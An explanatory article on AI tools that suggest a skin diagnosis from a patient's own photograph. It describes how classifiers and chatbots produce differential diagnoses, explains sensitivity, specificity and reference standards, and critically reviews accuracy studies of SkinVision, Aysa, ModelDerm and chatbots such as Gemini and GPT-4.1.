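# AI tools that suggest a diagnosis from a patient's photograph: accuracy, input checks and referral rules

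## What are these tools and how do they turn a photograph into a suggested diagnosis?

Photograph-based diagnosis tools are programs that analyze a picture someone has taken of their own body, most often of the skin, and suggest one or more conditions that could explain what it shows, usually with advice on whether to see a clinician. Some do only this, while others are general-purpose chatbots that accept photographs. People use both at home, before an appointment or instead of one, with whatever phone and lighting they have.

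Surveys of chatbot use cover all kinds of health questions, so they only hint at how many people send photographs. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 US adults surveyed in June use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In early 2026 polling by KFF, a health-policy organisation, 13% of adults had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool. This is a little closer to a measure of photo use, but it also includes uploads such as test results.

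### Dedicated apps, chatbots and clinicians' systems

A dedicated app is software trained and sold to assess one kind of photograph. SkinVision, a phone app for checking moles and other spots, is typical. The user marks a place on a body map, photographs the spot and gets a rating of low or high risk, with advice on what to do next. First Derm's *AI Dermatologist* runs in a web browser, costs $11.99 per use and returns up to five conditions that the picture resembles. Both companies state that their product does not diagnose, and First Derm describes its own as a search engine, but a user who sees melanoma at the top of the list may still take it as a diagnosis.

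General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. They were not designed specifically for moles, and also accept pictures of rashes, teeth or car engines. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, quotes a dentist whose patients now arrive expecting a lot of dental work because of what a chatbot told them about a photograph of their teeth.

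Results from the AI systems clinicians use do not carry over to a phone at home, mainly because clinic staff often photograph a mole through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens that fits onto a phone. The lens gives a clearer picture because it provides uniform magnification and cross-polarised light (Skin Analytics, *How to take good images*). In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) compared a purpose-trained network with two leading chatbot models, supplying an ordinary close-up and a dermoscopic picture of every lesion. The network relied mostly on the dermoscopic picture, which someone at home does not have.

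The tools also differ in who reads the result. A clinician can check the suggested diagnosis against an examination and the patient's history, but a patient may have nothing to check it against. The Hospitalist reported a hypothetical case from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which a company wants to turn its skin-cancer software into a product for patients. The company would have to make a new marketing submission, because the change could bring risks that the original review had not considered.

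### One photograph of a mole, from upload to advice

Suppose a woman photographs a dark mole on her calf. The tool usually sends the picture to a company's server, but Lynch's network is small enough to run in a phone's browser without uploading the picture.

An input check may come next, to decide whether the photograph is usable. These checks vary widely. First Derm accepts files between 300 KB and 2 MB, a limit that doesn't test what the photograph shows. Some apps won't take a photograph until software has found a lesion in the camera's view. With a chatbot, the check may be just a sentence in the instructions. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) told the three models they tested to judge first whether each image was good enough to grade. A worried person who asks a chatbot "what is this?"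 is unlikely to add that instruction.

The tool then encodes the photograph, which is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples, condenses the grid into a shorter set of numbers that represent the picture's visual features. The older design, still common in dedicated apps, is the convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across the whole picture. The early filters respond to edges and changes of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as an uneven border. According to SkinVision's *Hoe werkt de Smart Check*, the app's automated check uses this design. Vision-language models more often cut the picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which the language part of the model can process in the same way as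 words.

From here the two kinds of tool part ways.

Most dedicated apps use a classifier, a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. Its last layer computes a score for each category and converts the scores into shares of 100%. It usually does this by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the list has three categories, and the woman's mole scores 2.0 for a benign mole, 1.0 for seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) and 0.1 for melanoma. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the shares are 66%, 24% and 10%. Sorting the categories by share gives a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what is seen.

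A program trains the network to produce these scores by repeatedly adjusting its settings until its outputs fit the labels on a large set of pictures. SkinVision used more than 200,000 images, selected from a database of 3.5 million that dermatologists had reviewed. Lynch started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 68,011 skin images.

A classifier cannot suggest a disease that is not on its list, however obvious the disease is in the photograph. First Derm's standard version covers 44 conditions, and a newer one covers up to 68. The shares a classifier assigns to its categories always add up to 100%, so some category ranks first whatever the photograph shows.

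A chatbot uses a **vision-language model**, which has no such list. It produces its answer a fragment at a time, based on the encoded image, the user's words and the text so far. It can therefore name any condition that its training data covered, describe the mole, ask how long it has been there, or decline to answer. Much of how it responds depends on the instructions. Dolphin and Knowles asked their models for up to three ranked diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from one to five and a short clinical reason, and the models answered in that format.

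Those ratings and reasons are generated text too. A classifier's 10% for melanoma is a step in the calculation that produced its answer, whereas a chatbot's "four out of five" is a few more words of output, and the reason printed beside a diagnosis need not be what led to it. (A classifier's percentage can also be badly off, but one can at least trace where it came from.)

The woman now has one or more suggested diagnoses and needs to know what to do. Dedicated apps typically use fixed rules to decide what advice to give. SkinVision attaches advice to both of its risk ratings. First Derm advises anyone whose results mention melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the three most common skin cancers, to see a dermatologist in person, wherever the cancer appears in the list. A chatbot writes its advice in the same stream of text as the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Improving health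 intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a newer model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The reported improvement is in behaviour learned during training, which, unlike a fixed rule, is not guaranteed to occur every time.

A person may also review the photograph. SkinVision sends some automated checks to a panel of dermatologists and also sells a slower, specialist-only check that takes around 48 hours. Other services use the phone only as a camera. Garcillano's *How does the Color skin self-check work?* describes one in which a board-certified dermatologist reviews the pictures. Clinicians usually don't see a chatbot conversation unless the user shows it to them.

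### How researchers score the answers

Two measures matter most for a tool that flags people or clears them. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. If the developer of the three-category classifier flags anyone whose melanoma share is above 5%, the woman with 10% gets a warning, but at a threshold of 20% she does not. The lower threshold catches more melanomas but also alarms more healthy people. A tool that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless because its specificity would be zero.

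The likelihood that a warning is right is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Besides sensitivity and specificity, it depends heavily on who is using the tool. For illustration, suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, close to the 80.1% specificity SkinVision reports for clearly benign lesions. Among 1,000 users of whom 10 have skin cancer, it flags 9 of the 10, along with 198 of the 990 who don't have it. Only 9 of the 207 warnings, or about 4%, are correct. In a specialist clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the same tool gives 90 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so 33% are correct.

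Tools that return a list need a different measure. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the top-ranked diagnosis is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of the top three is right. The same score is more impressive when there are more diagnoses to choose from. Lynch's systems chose among six diagnoses, so three random guesses would include the right one half the time. The skin-photograph collection that Dolphin and Knowles used has 370 categories, so three random guesses would include the right one less than 1% of the time.

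Free-text answers are harder to score because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's wording matches a category. Dolphin and Knowles used a program that looked for synonyms and near matches, and they counted any answer it could not place as wrong. The program could not place about a tenth of the diagnoses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of their three models, because the model tended to use more specific phrases than the categories allowed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been good.

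### A biopsy and a panel's opinion

All of these measures need a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct. For a suspected skin cancer, this is normally a biopsy, in which a clinician removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Pathologists sometimes disagree over borderline moles, but a biopsy provides evidence that no photograph contains.

The weakness of biopsy is that only some lesions get one. Most rashes are never biopsied. Clinicians also do not cut out moles that look harmless, so a test set of biopsied lesions has too few of the ordinary moles that people photograph at home. All 200 lesions in Lynch's study had been biopsied, and Lynch points out that this made the benign ones harder than usual to diagnose, since each had worried a clinician enough to have it removed.

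Researchers sometimes ask a panel of dermatologists to label the photographs. The panel can label any photograph, but it has only the same limited picture as the tool, and its members often disagree. To measure how much, Dolphin and Knowles took 78 cases and compared one of three dermatologists with the other two on each case. They combined the pair's ranked lists, giving full weight to a leading diagnosis, half to the second and a third to the third. At least one of the dermatologist's diagnoses appeared somewhere on a colleague's list 74% of the time, but the dermatologist's leading diagnosis matched the pair's combined leading diagnosis only 29% of the time. The cases were harder than average, so the true level of agreement is probably higher. Even so, "agrees with dermatologists" can mean 74% or 29% for the same doctors and pictures, depending on how a match is counted.

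Agreement with a panel also doesn't reveal mistakes that the panel and the tool share. If three dermatologists and an app all classify an early melanoma as a harmless growth, the app's answer is counted as correct.

A study can also compare the software with a dermatologist, judging both against another standard. *Clinical and technical evidence*, from England's health guidance body NICE, summarises 14 studies of four skin-lesion tools, and 13 of the studies compared the software's accuracy with a dermatologist's. Outperforming a dermatologist on biopsied lesions is quite different from matching one on photographs of lesions that weren't biopsied.

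Companies sometimes report figures without a reference standard. First Derm reports that its software analysed more than 18,000 cases in May 2024 and identified 79 melanomas, 95 squamous cell carcinomas and 202 basal cell carcinomas. The company gives no biopsy results with these figures, so readers can tell how often the software produced each label but not how many of those people had cancer.

### Diagnosis and triage

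Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and from whom, which is a separate task from naming the disease. SkinVision's low and high ratings are triage without a named disease. Even within one tool, the most likely diagnosis can be harmless while the patient still needs care. For the woman with the mole, the most likely diagnosis is a benign mole, at 66%, but a 10% chance of melanoma is ample reason to have it looked at.

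A tool can misidentify the disease and still be right about the urgency. If a chatbot mistakes psoriasis for eczema, the patient needs a routine appointment either way. A more serious error occurred in Lynch's test, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma. Basal cell carcinoma also needs treatment, so a patient who believed the answer would still have reason to see a doctor. But it grows slowly and rarely spreads, so the patient might reasonably accept a wait that would be dangerous with a melanoma.

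Lynch asked a separate yes-or-no triage question about whether the patient could safely go home with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up. For one early melanoma on an ear, both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave a diagnosis of seborrhoeic keratosis and answered yes. For a seborrhoeic keratosis on a leg, both models gave actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, and advised against discharge. Top-1 accuracy counts the two diagnoses as equally wrong, even though the first error would leave a cancer in place and the second would lead to an unnecessary appointment.

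## How accurate are apps built to read skin photographs?

Most published accuracy figures for dedicated skin apps come from photographs that doctors or researchers took of people who had already come to a clinic. On these photographs, the better apps include the right diagnosis in their top three for roughly 85% to 95% of patients, although one of them did very badly on cancers. Accuracy was lower in the few tests that used photographs people took themselves. Little is known about how many cancers the apps miss when people use them at home, because a person who is wrongly reassured may never have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

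### Nine early studies

In *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) looked for every study up to April 2019 that compared a skin cancer app's answers with a biopsy, follow-up or an expert's judgement. They found nine studies, covering six named apps. Two of the apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, had already left the market after the US Federal Trade Commission investigated their claims.

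None of the nine studies had people photograph their own skin. Researchers took the pictures in seven, and the other two used archive pictures of moles that surgeons had removed. Patients chose which spots to check in only two studies, and a clinician chose in at least five.

Home users photograph whatever worries them, including scars, bites and skin tags. The studies mostly tested apps on pigmented moles, which apps recognise best, in patients whom doctors had already referred or booked for surgery. One study also left out harmless moles that resemble melanoma, even though these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

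The photographs were probably also better than a home user's. Researchers often followed a set protocol with a single phone, and some made up to ten attempts to get a usable picture. Six studies dropped lesions from the calculation if the app still couldn't rate them, and one of these dropped 45% of its lesions. Another study took at least three pictures of each mole and dropped the 31 of its 195 moles whose ratings conflicted or tied. A home user who took one picture of such a mole would have received one of the conflicting ratings, with no sign that a second picture might have changed it.

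The best results Freeman and colleagues found were a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79% for melanoma. They calculated that if 1,000 adults used an app with that accuracy and 30 of them had melanoma, it would miss four of the melanomas and give more than 200 people a false alarm. They expected the results to be worse when the public used the app.

### Patients photographed in an Indian clinic

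Later studies covered more patients and a wider range of diseases, but clinic staff or researchers usually still took the pictures. Two of these studies came from the same medical college hospital in Vijayapura, a semiurban town in India. *Analyzing the Predictability of an Artificial Intelligence App (Tibot)* (Marri, Inamadar and colleagues, 2023) tested Tibot, which sorts skin problems into 12 broad groups, such as eczema or fungal infection, on 600 patients. *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Inamadar, 2024) tested Aysa, which names individual diseases, on 700 patients.

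Both studies used a 12-megapixel phone in a well-lit room, and the apps also received answers to questions about the problem's site, duration and symptoms. The Tibot study used a dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference standard. In the Aysa study, two dermatologists verified each diagnosis, and suspicious lesions required biopsies.

Tibot ranked the right group first for 80.6% of patients and placed it in the top three for 96.1%. Aysa ranked the right diagnosis first for 71%, placed it in the top three for 86.1%, and included it among its eight suggestions for 95.1%. An app for 40 skin conditions gave similar results in a prospective clinical study of patients of colour. Its top-1 accuracy was 75.1% and its top-3 accuracy 89.6%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment*.

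The two Indian studies chose their patients in ways that probably helped the apps. Both excluded anyone who had already been treated, whereas people at home may well have tried a cream before opening an app. The Aysa study left out hair, nail and blistering diseases, which the app does not cover. The Tibot study left out patients whose condition needed further investigation, who are likely to be the ones a dermatologist can't diagnose by looking.

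Results for the same app can also differ a lot between samples. Marri and colleagues cite an earlier test of Tibot on 398 patients, with a top-1 accuracy of only 60.7%. They suggest that software updates and better pictures may explain the 20-point rise since then, but the two studies can't show how much either contributed.

Aysa did far worse on cancer than on common diseases. Of 20 patients with malignant tumours, it ranked the right diagnosis first for two and included it anywhere in its eight suggestions for five. Aysa identified most of the basal cell carcinomas as melanoma, which would still send the patient to a doctor, so the 10% first-choice accuracy overstates the danger to those patients. Twenty tumours are also too few for a precise estimate.

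Tibot recognised 9 of 11 suspicious tumours, a much better result, but on an easier test. The app only had to classify them as "suspicious tumour", not name the cancer, and the researchers included tumours that were already obvious to the eye.

### Photographs from people's own phones

In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023) tested Skin Image Search, an early First Derm product that covered 33 diseases, on 173 photographs from early 2018. People had taken the photographs themselves and sent them for advice to The Medical Concierge Group, a Ugandan telehealth company. Three general practitioners had reviewed each photograph, and the researchers used the doctors' majority or consensus diagnosis as the reference standard.

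The researchers removed 50 pictures because of blur, bad lighting, poor framing, pen marks or dressings. The app's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 21 of the remaining 123 pictures, or 17%, and its first suggestion was right for about 9%. First Derm's own figures for the same system were 69.9% for the top five and 31.6% for the first suggestion. People whose blurred pictures get no useful answer aren't helped either, and counting the 50 excluded pictures as failures lowers the top-five figure to 12%.

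Kamulegeya and colleagues attribute the app's errors to its training pictures, an estimated 5% to 10% of which showed black skin. Every patient in their test had very dark skin. Their explanation is plausible, but the diseases also differed from those in the training pictures, so the study can't separate the effect of skin colour from that of unfamiliar diseases. Fungal infections made up more than a quarter of the Ugandan pictures, and the app identified none of them. The version tested was also much older than the ones First Derm now sells.

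A larger test on the public's pictures gave better results. Han and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, ran ModelDerm, a free web app, on 1,282 consecutive pictures from a Reddit forum about melanoma. Its top-1 accuracy was 39.2% and its top-3 accuracy was 67.2%. General physicians who looked at the pictures scored 36.8% and 52.9%, and members of the public who searched the internet scored 19.2% and 24.4%. The app was clearly more accurate than an internet search. However, it had earlier matched dermatologists on curated hospital photographs, and those results overstated how well it would do on forum pictures.

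The biggest record of public use also comes from ModelDerm. In *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,691,032 requests from 371,757 people between July 2022 and January 2025. The server kept no photographs and the researchers had no later diagnoses, so they could not tell which users had cancer.

The team worked around this by estimating sensitivity and specificity from different sets of pictures. For specificity, they assumed that no user had cancer, so every cancer warning counted as false. In Korea, the app included a cancer among its three suggestions for 12.0% of requests, which gives a specificity of 88.0%. The true figure may be slightly higher, because some of the warnings were presumably correct.

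The 12% figure is per request, and users made four or five requests on average. Someone who checks several moles therefore has a more than 12% chance of getting at least one false warning.

Han, Cho and colleagues measured the app's sensitivity on 152,443 photographs that dermatology trainees or professional photographers had taken with high-end cameras at nine Korean university hospitals. Staff cropped each picture around the lesion and excluded any that were blurred, ambiguous or outside the 70 diseases in the set. The app included a cancer among its three suggestions for 78.2% of all cancers and 73.9% of melanomas. The researchers describe 78.2% as an ideal maximum, since sensitivity could be lower for people who have only poor pictures. They add that photographing the same lesion again over several days may catch some cancers that the app missed the first time.

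### SkinVision in hospitals

SkinVision has been tested more than most competing apps, and the results vary widely. In one Dutch hospital study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the original version flagged only 26% of cancers and precancerous lesions in a set that included non-pigmented lesions. After the company recalibrated the app for non-pigmented lesions and added questions about symptoms and appearance, it flagged 80% in the same set.

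A later SkinVision study reported a sensitivity of 95.1%, the highest of all, but Freeman and colleagues found good reasons to distrust it. Two thirds of its 285 cancers and precancerous lesions came from earlier studies in which experts took the pictures. The other 90 were melanomas from users who had uploaded a biopsy result after the app rated the spot as moderate or high risk, so that group could not include any melanoma the app had rated as low risk.

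Sangers and colleagues followed in 2022 with a Dutch multicentre study of 785 lesions. SkinVision reports that the study found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 80.1% for clearly benign lesions. But the specificity over all lesions was about 70%, judging by the range for the app's validation studies in Smak Gregoor and colleagues (2023), *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*.

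*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app rated lesions as suspicious 27 times as often as dermatologists did. Its sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 41.3% to 83.3%, depending on whether the reference standard was biopsy or the combined assessments of dermatologists and other software.

| SkinVision test | Lesions | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
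|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, pigmented moles | 144 | Melanoma | 73% | 83% | Freeman and colleagues |
| Original version, mixed lesions | 108 | Cancer or precancer | 26% | 75% | Freeman and colleagues |
| Revised version, mixed lesions | 108 | Cancer or precancer | 71% | 56% | Freeman and colleagues |
| Revised version with questions, mixed lesions | 108 | Cancer or precancer | 80% | 78% | Freeman and colleagues |
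| Earlier studies' and users' pictures combined | About 6,300 | Cancer or precancer | 95% | 78% | Freeman and colleagues |
| Dutch multicentre study, 2022 | 785 | Cancer or precancer | 87% | About 70% | SkinVision; Smak Gregoor and colleagues |
| Pigmented lesions, 2022 | 1,204 | Melanoma | 41–83% | 60–83% | *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions* |

The results of a large Belgian trial fall within the same range. Ghent University Hospital recruited 1,458 dermatology patients with worrisome lesions. According to the trial's registration on TrialX, a lesion needed at least one warning sign to qualify, such as rapid growth or a failure to heal. *Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone App*, a modelling study built on the trial, found the app less effective than standard care at detecting each of the three main skin cancers. Replying to press coverage, SkinVision called the Ghent study's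 83% sensitivity a solid result and pointed out that the data date from 2021 to 2023. At 83% sensitivity, the app misses about one case in six. The age of the data is a fair caveat, but it applies equally to the older studies with favourable results.

### SkinVision among the public

Dutch health insurers have paid for SkinVision since 2019, which has let researchers follow people who use it on their own phones. Smak Gregoor and colleagues compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 non-users. Users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous lesion, but also more likely to have claims for harmless growths. People who download such an app may already be worried about a spot, so the comparison can't show how many of the extra diagnoses the app caused. Dermatologists also reviewed the pictures and could change the advice, so the results don't measure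 the effect of the software alone.

A randomised trial avoids the bias that comes from comparing people who chose to download an app with people who didn't. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports the SPOT trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 19,009 members of a Dutch health insurer to free use of SkinVision or usual care, in a 3:2 ratio. After 12 months, 2.7% of the app group and 2.3% of the others had a skin cancer diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for benign lesions, for which 3.9% of the app group had claims against 2.6% of the others, or about 13 more people per 1,000. Average costs were also higher in the app group, at €63 per person against €47.

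MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* (2026) reports rates for melanoma of 0.26% with the app and 0.31% without it. Because these numbers are very small, the difference isn't evidence of harm, and it doesn't suggest a benefit either.

The trial may understate what the app can do. Its participants had nearly three times as many claims for cancers and precancerous lesions as the members who ignored the invitation. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suggested that people in the usual-care group were already motivated to have suspicious spots checked, which would leave the app little to add. The trial also measured the effect of offering the app, so it does not give a sensitivity for home photographs. SkinVision and the insurer funded the trial. Longer follow-up is under way.

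SkinVision announced in March 2026 that it would run a trial with the Mayo Clinic to support its application to the FDA. The trial should add evidence from the United States.

### Apps with little or no published evidence

SkinVision, Aysa and ModelDerm are unusual in having published results. A 2024 review in JAMA Dermatology found that only five of 41 AI apps for skin conditions had supporting evidence from a peer-reviewed journal, according to MDedge's *AI in Clinical Dermatology* (2024). Fewer than 40% of the apps had any input from a dermatologist.

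A newer review, by a task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology, found 38 AI apps for skin cancer screening on sale in Europe in 2026, and 32% of them disclosed some clinical validation, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). Only 13% addressed whether the app performs equally well across different populations or devices. These figures don't show that the evidence has improved since 2024, because the two reviews covered different kinds of app and disclosing a validation is a less demanding standard than publishing one in a journal.

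For most apps, then, a buyer has only the company's claims and other users' reviews. *AI Dermatologist: Skin Scanner*, from the Lithuanian company Acina (not the First Derm product with a similar name), advertises an accuracy of over 97%. *AI-powered apps and bots are barging into medicine*, a Reuters report published by Nation.Africa, describes two users' results. Daniel Thiberge, from New Jersey, submitted seven pictures of a small growth on his arm, and the app gave six of them a 75% to 95% risk of cancer. His dermatologist saw nothing worrying and thought a biopsy unnecessary. Another user submitted old photographs of a melanoma that surgeons had since removed, and the app labelled it benign.

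Reuters did not independently confirm either account, and Acina said it could not verify them. People with bad experiences are more likely to complain, so an error rate can't be calculated from these two cases or from the app's hundreds of one-star reviews. The 97% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which pictures Acina used. If 3% of the pictures in a test set show cancer, a program that labels every picture "benign" is right 97% of the time but misses every cancer.

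## How accurate are general-purpose chatbots on patients' photographs?

In the main test so far on photographs people took of their own skin, the best chatbot's leading diagnosis matched dermatologists' combined opinion less than a third of the time. An individual dermatologist did no better on the same pictures. Scores above 90% come from easier tests, with good photographs and only one disease to recognise. Most of the chatbots in these studies are older or cheaper than companies' current best models, so the figures are not an upper limit on what a chatbot can do.

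### Photographs from a search advertisement

The main test used photographs from SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, a public dataset from Google Research and Stanford University. Between March and November 2023, advertisements in web search results invited US internet users to submit one to three pictures of a skin problem, with details such as their age and symptoms. The dataset has 5,033 cases and more than 10,000 photographs, mostly taken with a handheld camera in household lighting. The contributors were using a search engine, often to look up something about their skin, so they probably resemble the people who now ask a chatbot.

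Most SCIN cases are common inflammatory or infectious conditions that had started recently, according to *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024). Cancer is rare. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* puts the malignant or premalignant share at 1.35%, but this is a rough number because the review's category figures add up to less than half of the dataset. A chatbot could therefore do well on SCIN and still be poor at recognising melanoma.

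One to three US dermatologists reviewed each case, and each named up to three diagnoses in order. Dolphin and Knowles needed cases with three reviews, and the public release has 716 of these. They kept only the 318 in which all three dermatologists had judged the photographs good enough to grade. This excluded more than half of the cases before any model was tested, and the results don't apply to photographs that a dermatologist would reject.

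The release also merges the three doctors' answers into one list, so the researchers had to infer which doctor gave each diagnosis. Each doctor's diagnoses run from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence suggests that another doctor's answers have begun. This method gave a usable split for only 78 cases. It fails, for instance, when all three doctors give a single diagnosis with full confidence, because the confidence never rises. It therefore tends to exclude easy cases, and it may also credit some diagnoses to the wrong doctor.

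### One dermatologist against two colleagues

Dolphin and Knowles used a leave-one-out design, comparing each of the three dermatologists in turn with the other two, which gave 234 comparisons. In each comparison, they also scored each model against the same two colleagues. If the dermatologist being compared had named only one diagnosis, the model was also allowed only one.

They scored agreement in four ways. Suppose the absent doctor lists eczema first and psoriasis second, one colleague lists psoriasis and then ringworm, and the other lists lichen planus (an itchy inflammatory rash) and then psoriasis.

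- **Any match:** at least one of the doctor's diagnoses is on either colleague's list. Psoriasis is, so the doctor passes.
- **Leading diagnosis on a list:** the doctor's first choice is on either colleague's list. Eczema is on neither, so the doctor fails.
- **Match with both:** at least one of the doctor's diagnoses is on both colleagues' lists. Psoriasis passes again.
- **Leading diagnosis matches the consensus:** the doctor's first choice is also the pair's combined first choice. Psoriasis, which both colleagues list, comes first in their combined ranking, so eczema fails.

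A model that answered "psoriasis, then eczema" would pass all four.

The table lists two figures for each model, the first from photographs alone and the second from photographs and the patient's details.

| Measure | Absent dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any match | 74.4% | 68.4% / 64.5% | 56.8% / 64.1% | 55.1% / 53.0% |
| Leading diagnosis on a list | 58.1% | 55.1% / 50.6% | 43.2% / 50.0% | 34.2% / 39.3% |
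| Match with both | 30.8% | 30.8% / 27.3% | 24.8% / 26.1% | 19.2% / 20.5% |
| Leading diagnosis matches the consensus | 28.6% | 29.1% / 25.1% | 21.8% / 22.6% | 17.1% / 22.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as the dermatologist from photographs alone on the two strictest measures and was six percentage points behind on the loosest. Its lead on the strictest measure, 29.1% against 28.6%, is a difference of one comparison out of 234. With only 78 cases, chance could easily move either figure by several points.

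Dolphin and Knowles estimate that Claude lost about five points on the strictest measure because their scoring program could not place some of its diagnoses. Adding those points would bring Claude's score close to Gemini's.

The scoring is also strict for everyone. SCIN has separate categories for fungal infections of the body, groin and feet. An answer that names the right infection but the wrong site earns no credit, even though the patient would often get much the same advice.

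### What it means to match doctors who disagree

These cases have no biopsy results, so nobody can check which diagnoses were right. A chatbot may match a dermatologist's rate of agreement without being right as often.

The disagreement limits how accurate the doctors can have been. When the absent doctor and the pair have different leading diagnoses, at most one of them can be right. They agreed in 28.6% of comparisons. Even if they were right every time they agreed, and one of them was right every time they differed, their average accuracy would be 64%. The true figure is probably lower, since sometimes both will have been wrong. This calculation counts a fungal infection at the wrong site as an error, so it somewhat understates how useful the doctors' answers were.

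On difficult photographs, with no examination and no questions, a cheap chatbot's first guess agrees with two specialists about as often as a third specialist's does. The claim that it equals a dermatologist is true here in that narrow sense. Much of the difficulty probably comes from the photographs. In a clinic, a dermatologist can also feel the skin, look at the rest of the body or take a sample, and the test didn't cover any of these.

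Two models can also agree with the panel equally often but make different mistakes. A model that usually named common conditions could agree with the panel quite often and still miss the occasional dangerous one. The four measures would not show this, because they count every disagreement equally.

A larger study, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on samples from SCIN, two other public collections and the records of a hospital dermatology service. GPT-4.1, the only commercial model, had the right diagnosis in its top three for 48.6% of the SCIN sample. The study also looked at severe conditions separately, and no model reached a sensitivity of 50% for them on any of the three public collections.

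That sensitivity is based on the models' diagnoses, which a second language model checked against a list of severe conditions. Its results closely matched dermatologists' judgements on a subset. The models were not asked directly whether the patient needed urgent care, and they might have done better at that.

GPT-4.1's top-3 accuracy fell to 24.65% on the hospital photographs. Hospital staff took these pictures, and 44% of the cases were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections. The lower figure suggests that the model may be less accurate on serious disease, but it is a poor estimate of the accuracy a typical person would get at home.

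Dermatologists also rated the written explanations from the four other models, whose weights anyone can download. When MedGemma, the best of them, got a hospital case wrong, its medical statements were mostly accurate, but its description of the skin was vague. Such an explanation can still sound convincing, so a patient may not notice that the answer is wrong.

### Adding the patient's details

In a second run, Dolphin and Knowles gave the models the patient's age, sex and skin type, the site of the problem, how long it had been there, whether it itched, and the patient's own description of the type of problem.

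Claude improved on all four measures, by as much as seven percentage points. Gemini got worse on all four, by about four points. GPT-4o mini improved on three and got slightly worse on the least strict. The researchers don't explain these differences. In a sample of 78, a four-point change is only about three cases. But the details almost closed the gap between Claude and Gemini, so a ranking of the models from photographs alone may not hold for someone who also describes their symptoms.

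Jiang and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they had far more cases. Adding the referring clinician's note raised GPT-4.1's top-3 accuracy on the hospital photographs from 24.65% to 38.93%. Part of the gain came from notes in which the clinician had already suggested a diagnosis. Accuracy was 46.61% with those notes and 32.24% with purely descriptive ones.

Adding a descriptive note also led GPT-4.1 to change 33% of the answers it had got right from the photographs alone to wrong ones. The overall score still rose because the notes corrected a larger number of wrong answers. A patient's own description could have the same mixed effect, and a patient's guess at the diagnosis is probably less reliable than a clinician's.

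Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) prompts the patient for details during a conversation. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This version keeps a summary of the information the patient has given, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information. If it needs a photograph of a rash, it prompts the patient for one, describes the visible features and then updates the diagnoses.

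The researchers compared AMIE with 19 primary care physicians in 105 scenarios. Actors playing the patients consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, without being told which was which. Some scenarios used SCIN photographs, and others used heart tracings or medical documents. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians' overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for the skin photographs alone. The journal version, *Advancing conversational diagnostic AI with multimodal reasoning* (Saab, Park and colleagues, 2026), describes the study as exploratory.

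In a separate automated test, software simulated the patients. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 54% of the SCIN cases, and the right diagnosis was among its top three in 61%. The same Gemini model without AMIE's interview structure scored 49% and 54%, so the structure helped a little.

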